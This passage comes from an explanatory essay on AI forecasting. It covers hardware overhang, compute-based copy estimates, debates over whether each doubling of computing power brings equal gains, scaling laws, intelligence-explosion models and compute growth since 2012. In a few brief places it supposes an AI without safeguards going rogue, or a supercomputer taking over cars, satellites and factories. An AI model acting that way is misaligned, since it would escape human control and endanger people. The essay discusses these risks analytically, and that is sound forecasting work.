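speed of the cluster: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

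speed one copy needs: 10 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

copies: 2.3 × 10¹⁸ / 2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 million

This ignores limits on memory and the losses that keep real chips below full speed. Even so, a company that had spent everything it could on training would finish with enough computing power to run about a million copies. That surplus would exist without any software delay, whereas under Shulman and Sandberg's argument, a surplus of that size would take a delay of 30 years, according to the table above.

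The size of the model makes no difference to the result. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, three times as much as producing a token does. The number of parameters therefore cancels out:

copies = 3 × training tokens / (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)

The surplus is so large because neural networks need far more text than people do. The model in the example trains on about 33 trillion tokens, which a person reading 10 tokens a second would need around 100,000 years to read nonstop. Suppose a new method needed only 4 billion tokens, or 20 years of waking life at roughly the same speed. After a 100-day training run, the cluster could then run only about 140 copies. If human-level AI comes from a new method that learns as quickly as a child, the outcome could be much closer to Sandberg's gradual case.

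The writer devrandom (2024) reached a similar answer using figures for real hardware in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of this kind, enough to run 50 copies at 40 tokens a second, so the whole cluster could run about 1.2 million copies. One commenter estimated that humans think at about 9 tokens a second, which would make each copy more than four times as fast as a person.

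Much of the criticism in the comments on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* was about memory. Copies of a model can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written. In Llama 3 this takes about a third of a megabyte per token. A copy that keeps 128,000 tokens in working memory, or about four hours of human thought by one commenter's estimate, needs around 42 gigabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, Meta's cluster has room for about 45,000 such copies, which is a small fraction of devrandom's figure but still a large overhang.

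The same commenter thought AGI would probably need a brain-sized model of about 100 trillion parameters. Even if each copy's working memory were only 1% of the model's size, a million copies would take around 10 million chips. But to train such a model in 100 days on 33 trillion tokens, a company would already need nearly 6 million H100s running at 40% of full speed, and those would have enough memory for over 400,000 copies.

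devrandom later found a better reason to doubt the scenario. OpenAI's "o" series of models, which began in 2024, generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the first AGI has to produce 1,000 tokens for every one that a person would think, a million copies do the work of only a thousand people. It might even need so much computation per task that its makers could barely afford to use it, which is the situation Shulman and Sandberg expected for an early AI.

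How gradual the transition to an early AI would be depends on how much the AI costs to run as well as on when it arrives. The first human-level system could take its makers' entire training budget and still be cheap to copy.

### What the extra copies could do

Sandberg's explanation for AI's slow progress is hard to reconcile with his prediction of a sudden explosion. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten, many AI copies working at human speed should have the same problem. Running the AI faster would help more, since at 1,000 times human speed a year of thought takes less than nine hours. But Cannell later estimated that graphics cards couldn't run one copy that fast, and even a very fast AI would have to wait for experiments to finish.

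Sandberg was unsure what would limit an intelligence explosion. Early in 2011 he asked a mailing list which bottleneck mattered most, suggesting candidates such as the supply of investment, the need to gather information by experiment, the complexity of software and the available hardware. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes his message and argues that none of these is a good reason to think an explosion couldn't happen.

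Economists' models of research make the disagreement more precise. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that improve software while hardware stays fixed. The result depends heavily on σ, a measure of how easily thinking can substitute for computing power in research. If σ is above 1, more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by choosing experiments more carefully, and an intelligence explosion is plausible. If σ is below 1, the shortage caps what any number of researchers can contribute. Progress could then explode only if each software advance made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

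Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, lean towards a fast outcome. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, automated researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. These arguments depend on the surplus hardware that Shulman and Sandberg described, though most of it now comes from hardware bought for training rather than from years of waiting for software.

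Surplus chips also need electricity and buildings. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by comparing the computing power that a given capability needs with what the available infrastructure can support. If there is eight times the required capacity when software reaches human level, infrastructure stays ahead. If there is less than the required capacity, developers would know how to build a human-level system before they could deploy it, and would have to wait for construction to catch up. Such a system would be the kind of hardware-limited AI that Sandberg thought would arrive early and change things gradually.

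Whether extra copies cause a sudden change also depends on what the hardware was doing before. A company that trains a human-level system will probably have spent the previous year running a very large number of copies of a slightly weaker one. If those copies were already doing much of the company's research, the new system speeds up work that was already fast. A sharp jump is more likely if the older system was nearly useless for research and the new one is useful.

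### Slowing Moore's law

Sandberg worried that AI might arrive late and suddenly. After decades of disappointment, hardly anyone would be ready for a breakthrough. There would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever had it first would gain so much that they would be tempted to cut corners on safety. He wanted institutions in place beforehand to help researchers recognise the danger and to limit arms races. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law.

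Slower hardware progress would shrink the surplus. If hardware prices halved every three years instead of every 18 months throughout a 15-year software delay, the surplus would be 32 copies instead of about 1,000. But slower hardware would also delay any research that depends on it, so the software might take longer and some of the surplus would build up anyway. Sandberg also saw a political problem, asking, "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" The policy is most useful when AI seems to be making no progress, which is when people have least reason to pay for it.

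His alternative was to make AI arrive sooner, while hardware was still scarce. Researchers could try to remove the software obstacles early, though he assumed that somebody would already have done this if it were easy. They could also work harder on brain scanning and neuroscience, so that whole brain emulation came first. He thought emulations would be easier to make safe than designed AI. Even if the neuroscience only gave AI researchers the insights they lacked, AI would still arrive earlier, with less spare hardware. The risk was that neuroscience might stall as well, and the first emulation would then arrive late, when there was a large hardware surplus.

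AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a similar argument for speed among the reasons people still give against a slowdown: faster work now may make later progress smoother. The argument is weaker if most of the surplus comes from training, because training AI would still take more computing power than running it, however early AI arrived. It also assumes that the supply of hardware is fixed in advance, but successful AI increases the supply by attracting investment in chips and power stations.

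Before the talk, several writers had proposed regulating AI to slow the field and leave more time for safety, according to Shulman (2009) in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Believers in the Singularity replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

In 2012 gwern argued that chip factories were a better target than software. The essay *Slowing Moore’s Law*, which gwern also posted on Less Wrong, starts from estimates that emulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s. That power depends on better chips, which only a few companies can make. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's production. Twenty manufacturers had mastered older chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five had reached 20 to 22 nanometres. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5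 billion by 2010. Governments could withdraw the industry's research subsidies, regulate it or impose penalties, and a factory would be very hard to hide.

One objection is that regulation would push the industry into smaller factories in more places. gwern replied that chip-making is concentrated because large factories make chips much more cheaply. If regulation did scatter the industry, chips would become more expensive and progress would still slow, which was the aim.

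This is a strong argument that governments could slow Moore's law if they agreed to. The objection about competition still stands, because the countries with the factories would have to give up much of the benefit of owning them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, but it did so to hold back China while its own companies carried on.

The policy would also do a lot of harm. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries most, and gwern noted that slower economic growth kills people. Justifying this harm would take a very solid case, which gwern said the essay didn't contain. The essay took such a case as given and examined whether the policy could work.

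gwern and Sandberg also had different reasons for considering the policy. gwern was asking how to delay emulations, which some people regarded as untrustworthy and dangerous, so that AI designed from scratch would be more likely to come first. Sandberg thought emulations were the safer of the two and wanted to bring them forward. A government that slowed chip-making to shrink the overhang might therefore also delay the technology he hoped would arrive before designed AI.

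## Whether each doubling of computing power buys the same gain

Shulman and Sandberg worried about surplus hardware because they thought an AI with a thousand times more hardware would be far more powerful. In the 2010 post *The Curve of Capability*, the Less Wrong member rwallace argued that extra hardware adds much less power than that. He was trying to develop AGI himself, and had once expected AI to take off suddenly, but had come to think that the way technology improves makes this very unlikely.

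### The rule

In the late 1980s rwallace added half a megabyte of memory to his Amiga computer, and around 2010 he added 2,048 megabytes to a PC. The second upgrade was four thousand times larger, but he got about the same benefit from both, because each doubled the computer's memory. He proposed as a general rule that "each doubling tends to bring about the same increase in capability".

Chess programs seem to gain roughly the same number of points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of a player's strength, each time their computing power doubles. Go was an exception for a long time. In the 1990s the best Go programs relied on knowledge that programmers had coded by hand, and a faster processor didn't help some of them at all. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that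 win most often. After that, Go programs also gained a roughly constant amount from each doubling.

Chip design is the most important example for AI because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. By rwallace's account, each generation takes twice as much computation to design as the last, but the computers used to design it are also twice as fast. Each design therefore takes as long as the one before, and computing power grows at a steady exponential rate. He expected AI that improves AI to follow the same pattern. He didn't expect growth to accelerate so that, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

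A commenter called Perplexed pointed out that "the same increase" could mean the same amount or the same percentage. rwallace replied that he meant a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which is a power law:

capability = *c* × resources^*p*

Every doubling then multiplies capability by 2^*p*, which raises it by the same percentage each time. A program that starts at 100 and gains 10% per doubling reaches about 1,745 after thirty doublings, while one that gains 10 points per doubling reaches only 400. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points per doubling, so one of rwallace's main examples doesn't seem to fit his own rule.

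### What an Elo point measures

Tim Tyler, who had argued with Cannell about the brain that August, noticed that Elo ratings have an exponent hidden in them. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the odds in the stronger player's favour are

odds = 10^(*D*/400)

A 400-point lead in Elo rating means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Suppose, for illustration, that a chess program gains 70 points per doubling of computing power. Each doubling then multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5. Since 2^0.58 is also about 1.5, the odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.58.

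| Doublings | Computing power | Rating gain | Odds against an opponent who was equal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 70 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 350 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 700 | 56 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,400 | about 3,200 to 1 |

Chess fits rwallace's power law after all if capability means odds of winning rather than rating points. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the same confusion affects claims about progress over time. People say that chess programs improve linearly, which is roughly true in Elo points, but their odds of winning improve exponentially, and neither scale is the correct one. Intelligence is even harder to measure, because people don't agree on how to rank AI systems, let alone how far apart to place them.

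This makes the rule much less informative, because people who are free to choose any scale can often find one on which each doubling adds the same amount.

rwallace's treatment of the atomic bomb has this problem. Nuclear explosives hold about a million times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, which looks like a jump. He compared deaths instead. Estimates for Hiroshima run from 90,000 to 166,000, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed over 100,000, so on this measure the new weapon was in line with the old ones. Measured by deaths per bomb, it was nothing like them. He had an answer, which was that making the first bombs took 130,000 workers and $2 billion, but this moves the discussion from what the weapon could do to what it cost.

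The remaining, weaker claim is that progress is regular, with no sudden jumps or stalls as resources multiply. Most of the replies were about whether that is true.

### Algorithms that jump

One member had already changed their mind about this in August 2010. They had argued that a sudden takeoff was unlikely because an AI would have to double and redouble its hardware, not just rewrite its software. They thought that not giving the machine its own credit card would be an effective safeguard. They also thought that chips improve slowly because factories have to work to very fine tolerances, and that cleverer ideas wouldn't help much with that. Two days later they added that they had overlooked small software changes, such as reducing the maximum number of inputs to each artificial neuron from 8 to 7, which might unexpectedly improve performance by several orders of magnitude.

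The same member then put a 30% chance on at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs being sudden, a 10% chance on that happening without adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance on an AI without safeguards going rogue:

30% × 10% × 10% = 0.3%

They called this risk of disaster completely unacceptable.

JoshuaZ made a similar point in reply to rwallace, with an example from mathematics. RSA-129 is a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977, challenging anyone to find its two prime factors. He recalled an estimate that factoring it would take 10¹⁵ years at a billion steps a second, and at least hundreds of years if Moore's law continued. He wrote that new algorithms made it possible only a few years later.

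Some of these details are wrong. The task took 17 years, until 1994, and Moore's law alone would have taken about 75, since 50 doublings at 18 months each multiply speed by 10¹⁵. But his main point holds up very well. The successful attempt used about 5,000 MIPS-years of computing, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions, while the old estimate implies about 3 × 10³¹ steps. Better algorithms had cut the work by a factor of at least 10¹⁴, equivalent to more than 46 doublings of computing power.

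rwallace answered with a version of Amdahl's law. If a task makes up 5% of a job, doing it infinitely fast saves only 5% of the time. Jordan, who worked in applied mathematics, said that breakthroughs in his field often dealt with the major part of a problem. rwallace replied that there is always a bigger problem of which that one is only 5%, and Jordan accused him of moving the goalposts.

Jordan was right, because no example can disprove a rule if its defenders can always point to a bigger problem. In this debate, though, the bigger problem is AI research, and a faster way to factor numbers wouldn't speed up much of that. A new algorithm would have to help with most of the work at once to cause a takeoff.

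JoshuaZ suggested a kind of algorithm that might break the curve. For many puzzles, such as fitting a timetable to a long list of constraints, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Whether such a method exists is the "P versus NP" problem. JoshuaZ put most of his probability of a sudden takeoff on such a method existing and being practical, although he was 97% sure that none exists. Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI safety researcher, put the chance nearer one in a million before conceding that this was overconfident. He thought a takeoff could happen without such a method. rwallace agreed that a practical method of this kind would defeat his argument, so he accepted that an algorithm could in principle break the curve, but he expected ordinary discoveries to be too small to do so.

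A large discovery later came in Go. By gwern's count, the median forecast in a 1997 poll of Go programmers was that a program would match the world champion in 2050. gwern expected it by 2030. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Odds of 494 to 1 correspond to a lead of nearly 1,080 Elo points, or about 15 doublings of computing power at the illustrative 70 points each. Not all of this lead came from better methods, because AlphaGo also used powerful hardware, especially in training.

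In the comments on the post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a programmer doubted that ten or a hundred times more computing power would decide who succeeded at building AI. As a postgraduate, he had researched factory scheduling on a supercomputer. He used every cycle he could get and wished for more, but thought he could have written practically the same paper on an old 286, a 1980s personal computer. Someone replied that the owners of large server farms were still five to ten years ahead of everyone else in hardware.

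### Apes, and other exceptions

One reader suspected that rwallace had noticed a couple of cases of diminishing returns and then kept looking for more. rwallace denied it and said he had deliberately chosen fields known for rapid progress. This answers the charge that he picked slow fields, but he could still have picked ones where progress was smooth. Another commenter named agriculture, industrialisation and computers as large changes that the post leaves out.

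The post discusses one exception, human evolution. Over five or six million years our ancestors' brains grew about threefold, which is only 1.6 doublings, and the result was language, science and control of the planet. rwallace's explanation was that chimpanzees see, move and handle social life extremely well but almost entirely lack the ability to reason with symbols. Evolution had only this one gap to fill, so a small change had an enormous effect.

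He gave two reasons why AI wouldn't repeat this. Researchers had already worked on every approach that seemed even slightly promising, so there was no neglected area left for someone to suddenly fill in. And engineers copy each other, whereas dolphins couldn't copy the apes' new abilities, so no single group would pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the post supported the claim that this was the only such jump. He saw chimpanzees as complete animals designed for their environment rather than lopsided ones. Some changes had turned out to make them vastly more capable, and he thought there might be others, such as an AI rewriting its own code. Perplexed thought the important change was that language let people share and accumulate knowledge, which made groups far cleverer even where individuals were not.

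Yudkowsky has the better argument. Nobody studying apes six million years ago could have listed "symbolic reasoning" as the missing part, so people in 2010 had little reason to trust their own list of AI's missing parts. Some researchers were already working on deep neural networks, as rwallace's argument requires, but the field still changed rapidly once everyone else took them up. rwallace's point about copying is stronger. Copying makes a takeover by one small group less likely, though it wouldn't stop AI as a whole from improving suddenly.

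Jordan objected that people's brains are all about the same size, yet the best scientists do things that no number of other people can do. rwallace suspected that extra IQ stops mattering much above 130. Shulman cited evidence that scientific achievement and income keep rising with IQ well beyond that.

### Neural scaling laws

Neural networks later allowed a much better test of the rule, because researchers could train many models of the same kind and vary only their size, data and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models. They measured loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. When they divided training compute, *C*, between model size and data in what they thought was the best way, they found that

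loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

One doubling multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−3), about 5.0%. Doubling its training compute lowers the loss to 2.9 and raises the probability to about 5.5%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computing power.

This is the straight line on logarithmic scales that rwallace had described, and some of the trends held across more than seven factors of ten. Later researchers found the same general shape but revised the numbers. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

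Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also has a floor, because even a perfect model can't always know which word comes next. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, re-examined the DeepMind data in 2024 and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit puts the floor at about 1.82, and implies that a doubling removes about 12% of the loss above it. For a model with a loss of 2.00, this is

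12% × (2.00 − 1.82) ≈ 0.02

or about 1% of the total, compared with 3.4% on the 2020 formula. Whether each doubling still buys the same gain depends, as with Elo, on what one measures. The percentage of the loss above the floor stays constant, while the percentage of the total loss shrinks.

Developers now also spend a great deal of computing power on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, and on longer chains of reasoning. In charts OpenAI published for its o1 model in September 2024, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of either kind of computing. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes in 2025 and found that a hundredfold increase in computing for reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%.

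Reasoning for longer raised o1's odds of success from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold gain, or 1.5 times per doubling of computing power. That rate happens to match the one in the chess illustration. Extra reinforcement learning improved the odds fourfold, or about 1.2 times per doubling.

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so no straight line on such a chart can continue for long. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-card time. They fitted S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling. Most of the choices they tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, and a few changed the ceiling itself. The limits may be lower where no program can check the answers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks with no clear way to rate the output.

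These results support part of rwallace's rule, namely that progress requires multiplying inputs and is usually smooth while the method stays the same. Researchers can often predict how much ten times the computing power will lower a model's loss. But each method has its own curve, and Chinchilla improved on earlier models without more training compute. Researchers also can't tell from a loss curve which tasks the next model will be able to do.

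### Why a smooth curve can still explode

A scaling law relates capability to computing power, but it doesn't predict how fast computing power, or the software that uses it, will grow. Feedback can affect that growth. A commenter called saturn complained that rwallace had glossed over recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. rwallace replied that chip design was already an example and had produced steady growth.

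Others answered that people still did the essential thinking. A process with many steps can't go faster than its slowest one, and as long as human engineers do that step, progress stays at a human pace. The commenter soreff, who worked on chip-design software, said waiting for the programs to run was also a major bottleneck. So faster computers did help, but the industry's record couldn't show what would happen once machines did every step.

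Even if machines did everything, rwallace's conclusion would depend on one number. Suppose computers double in speed each generation, design takes only computing time, and the first generation takes two years.

| Work needed to design each generation, compared with the last | Time each generation takes, compared with the last | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Half | 4 years |
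| 1.5 times | Three-quarters | 7.5 years |
| 2 times | The same | 20 years |
| 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 67 years |

rwallace's figure of 2 gives steady exponential growth, but it lies exactly on the boundary between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. The first row is a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which the times of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years however many generations there are. Every row is compatible with a smooth scaling law.

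Software has the same boundary. *Why AI may not foom*, a later forum post, takes an AI's intelligence to be roughly the quality of its software multiplied by its hardware, and expects the easiest improvements to come first. Tom Davidson has modelled a loop in which better software makes the same chips do more software research, which makes the software better again. As *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises his view, this loop can either die down or run away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the equation behind models of this kind. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and the hardware is fixed, then

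growth of *A* per year = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because they get in each other's way. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, even with diminishing returns to extra researchers and ideas that get harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last, and if the first takes a year, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in under eight years. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

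*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Training a model or building a chip takes some minimum time, so an explosion would probably settle into exponential growth once the rounds stopped getting shorter. This gives rwallace some support, but that growth could still be far faster than the exponential growth human researchers produce.

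rwallace offered a way to prove him wrong: find a case in which self-improvement sustains faster-than-exponential growth. Such a case would refute his rule, but it wouldn't establish how far the growth would go. Nor does steady growth so far rule out an explosion, because the boundary depends on how returns behave at levels of capability that nobody has yet measured. The choice between Elo points and odds makes no difference here, since if one of them grows without limit by some date, so does the other.

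An AI can also change the world greatly without breaking rwallace's rule. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* describes a supercomputer that starts at 10²⁰ operations a second and gets stuck at 10²⁵, a rise of fewer than 17 doublings, and suggests it might still be able to take over cars, satellites and factories. If AI researchers worked ten times faster than people, with no acceleration after that, they would make a decade's progress every year.

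## Computing power after 2010 and how much it explains

rwallace assumed that computing power would keep doubling at the steady pace of chip design. Within two years the developers of neural networks had begun to double their training compute several times faster than that, mostly by spending more money.

### A billionfold increase in thirteen years

The usual starting point is AlexNet, the neural network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest run in the same data is for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so

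5.0 × 10²⁶ / 4.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 2³⁰

Thirty doublings in a little under 13 years is one about every five months.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM (translation) | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 120 |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go) | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
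| GPT-4 (language and images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

Picking record-breaking models slightly exaggerates the typical growth rate. Epoch's own trend line, based on 428 notable models released since 2010, rises 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Individual models vary widely around that trend. For example, DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, came out a year after AlexNet and used less than a hundredth as much computing power.

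The recent figures are also less certain, because companies now keep them secret. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, working backwards from Anthropic's remark that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". But an error of a factor of three would change the total of thirty doublings by less than two.

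In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The record should have passed 3 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations by then if it had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch reports for leading language models since 2020. Developers have more likely stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. Growth may have slowed instead, but spending on computing kept rising steeply.

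### Where the growth came from

Moore's law explains very little of this. Over 13 years, doubling every two years gives

2^(13/2) ≈ 90

and doubling every 18 months gives

2^(13/1.5) ≈ 400

Someone in 2012 who assumed that Moore's law would continue and budgets would stay fixed would have expected the largest training run of 2025 to use 90 to 400 times as much computing power as AlexNet. The actual largest run used between 2.6 million and 12 million times the expected amount.

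Chips improved at roughly the expected pace. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with its P100, launched in 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, and performs about 200 times better, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 49% a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 180 over 13 years.

The figure of 180 already includes the gains from specialised hardware. Dally estimates that design work produced most of the speed-up in Nvidia's chips. Without it, the computing power available to buyers would have fallen well behind Moore's law.

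Dividing the billionfold growth by 180 gives an increase in spending of about six million times. The true increase was probably larger, because Krizhevsky's gaming cards were much cheaper for their speed than the data-centre chips in Epoch's comparison.

Developers used the money to buy more chips and to run them for longer. Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into three parts: chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the growth depends on its logarithm. For the number of chips, the share is

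ln 1.69 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) ≈ 41%

Longer runs account for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three rates multiply to a factor of about 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch measures directly, because different models are missing different data.

Krizhevsky had used two graphics cards. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman counts 800 for a Google network in 2016 and 16,384 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

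Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in computing power. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes no economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a team that starts later can overtake one that is still training. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need even more chips to stay on trend.

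The supply of chips also limits how fast the largest training runs can grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of the world's new computing power has to double every year. That share still had some room to grow in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power.

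Budgets have grown faster recently. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that the cost of training leading models had risen two- to threefold a year for eight years. By November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes the cost of running its models for customers.

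### Who expected the spending

Hardly any of the forecasts discussed in 2010 included such an increase. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated how much computing a given sum would buy, and Legg extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom compared projects with different budgets but didn't forecast that budgets would grow. The AGI-09 participants barely changed their dates when they imagined an extra $100 billion.

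Legg came closest, if he remembers correctly that around 2001 he expected better algorithms to attract investment in computing and data. Sandberg's picture of a first AI that takes up most of Google's servers also looks realistic now, although he didn't forecast that companies would build data centres for AI.

The omission is odd, because Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress before 1990 on the shrinking budget for each researcher's machine. The same reasoning implies that AI progress should speed up if budgets grow. But he expected the owners of expensive machines to have better uses for them than AI research. By the 2020s, training AI was among the most valuable uses of such machines.

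### How much better the methods became

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result with less computation. *Machine Learning Trends* estimates, from comparisons of language models of different dates, that better methods have been worth a doubling of computing power every 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold increase a year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the prices of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better methods. Removing the effect of the 49% yearly improvement in chips leaves a 3.4-fold to 6.7-fold fall, which still overstates the contribution of methods because it includes price cuts by companies. The figures also cover only the cost of using a model, which can fall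 without training getting any cheaper.

By Epoch's figures, the price of using a model has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level of performance. This wide range casts doubt on any single rate of algorithmic progress.

Comparing two OpenAI models makes the improvement easier to see. OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the model struggled with arithmetic on large numbers. In 2025 the company used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice as much, to train gpt-oss-20b, which solves difficult competition mathematics. Hardware still explains some of this improvement, because OpenAI developed gpt-oss-20b with techniques from much larger models.

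The table divides up the yearly growth in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, using the published rates at face value. It splits the 4.7-fold growth in training compute into chips and money. Shares are logarithmic, as before, and rounded.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if methods improve 1.8-fold | Share if methods improve 5.3-fold |
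|---|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49 | 19% | 12% |
| More dollars | 3.2 | 54% | 36% |
| Better methods | 1.8 or 5.3 | 28% | 52% |

On either estimate, the falling price of computing, which the hardware argument of 2010 relied on, contributed less than a fifth.

### Gains that appear only at scale

This division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing for models of every size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption in 2025. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. When Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models and added published estimates for the others, they could account for a factor of less than 100.

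Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which processes many words at once. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Including this effect brought the total to nearly 7,000.

Suppose a developer starts with a small LSTM and ends with a transformer that uses a million times more computing power. If the developer adds the computing power first, it seems to help only moderately, and the switch to a transformer seems to help a great deal. If the developer switches first, the switch seems to help only a little, and most of the improvement seems to come from the computing power.

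The same problem arises in chess. Christiano described experiments comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. Modern software could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost to well under a thousandth. By this measure, hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 level, but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level because extra computing power hardly helps the old programs there.

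### Yudkowsky's case against brain-based forecasts

In the 2020s, people again disputed whether anyone could have used hardware to predict when AI would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander described her method in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She then allowed for better methods and worked out when someone could afford the training run.

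This was the hardware argument with two important corrections. It included the computation needed to train the AI as well as to run it, and it allowed for growing budgets. Cotra also divided her probability among several estimates of the computation required. The lowest, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, and the highest, about 10⁴¹, was that of all the brains in evolutionary history. Her median date was around 2050.

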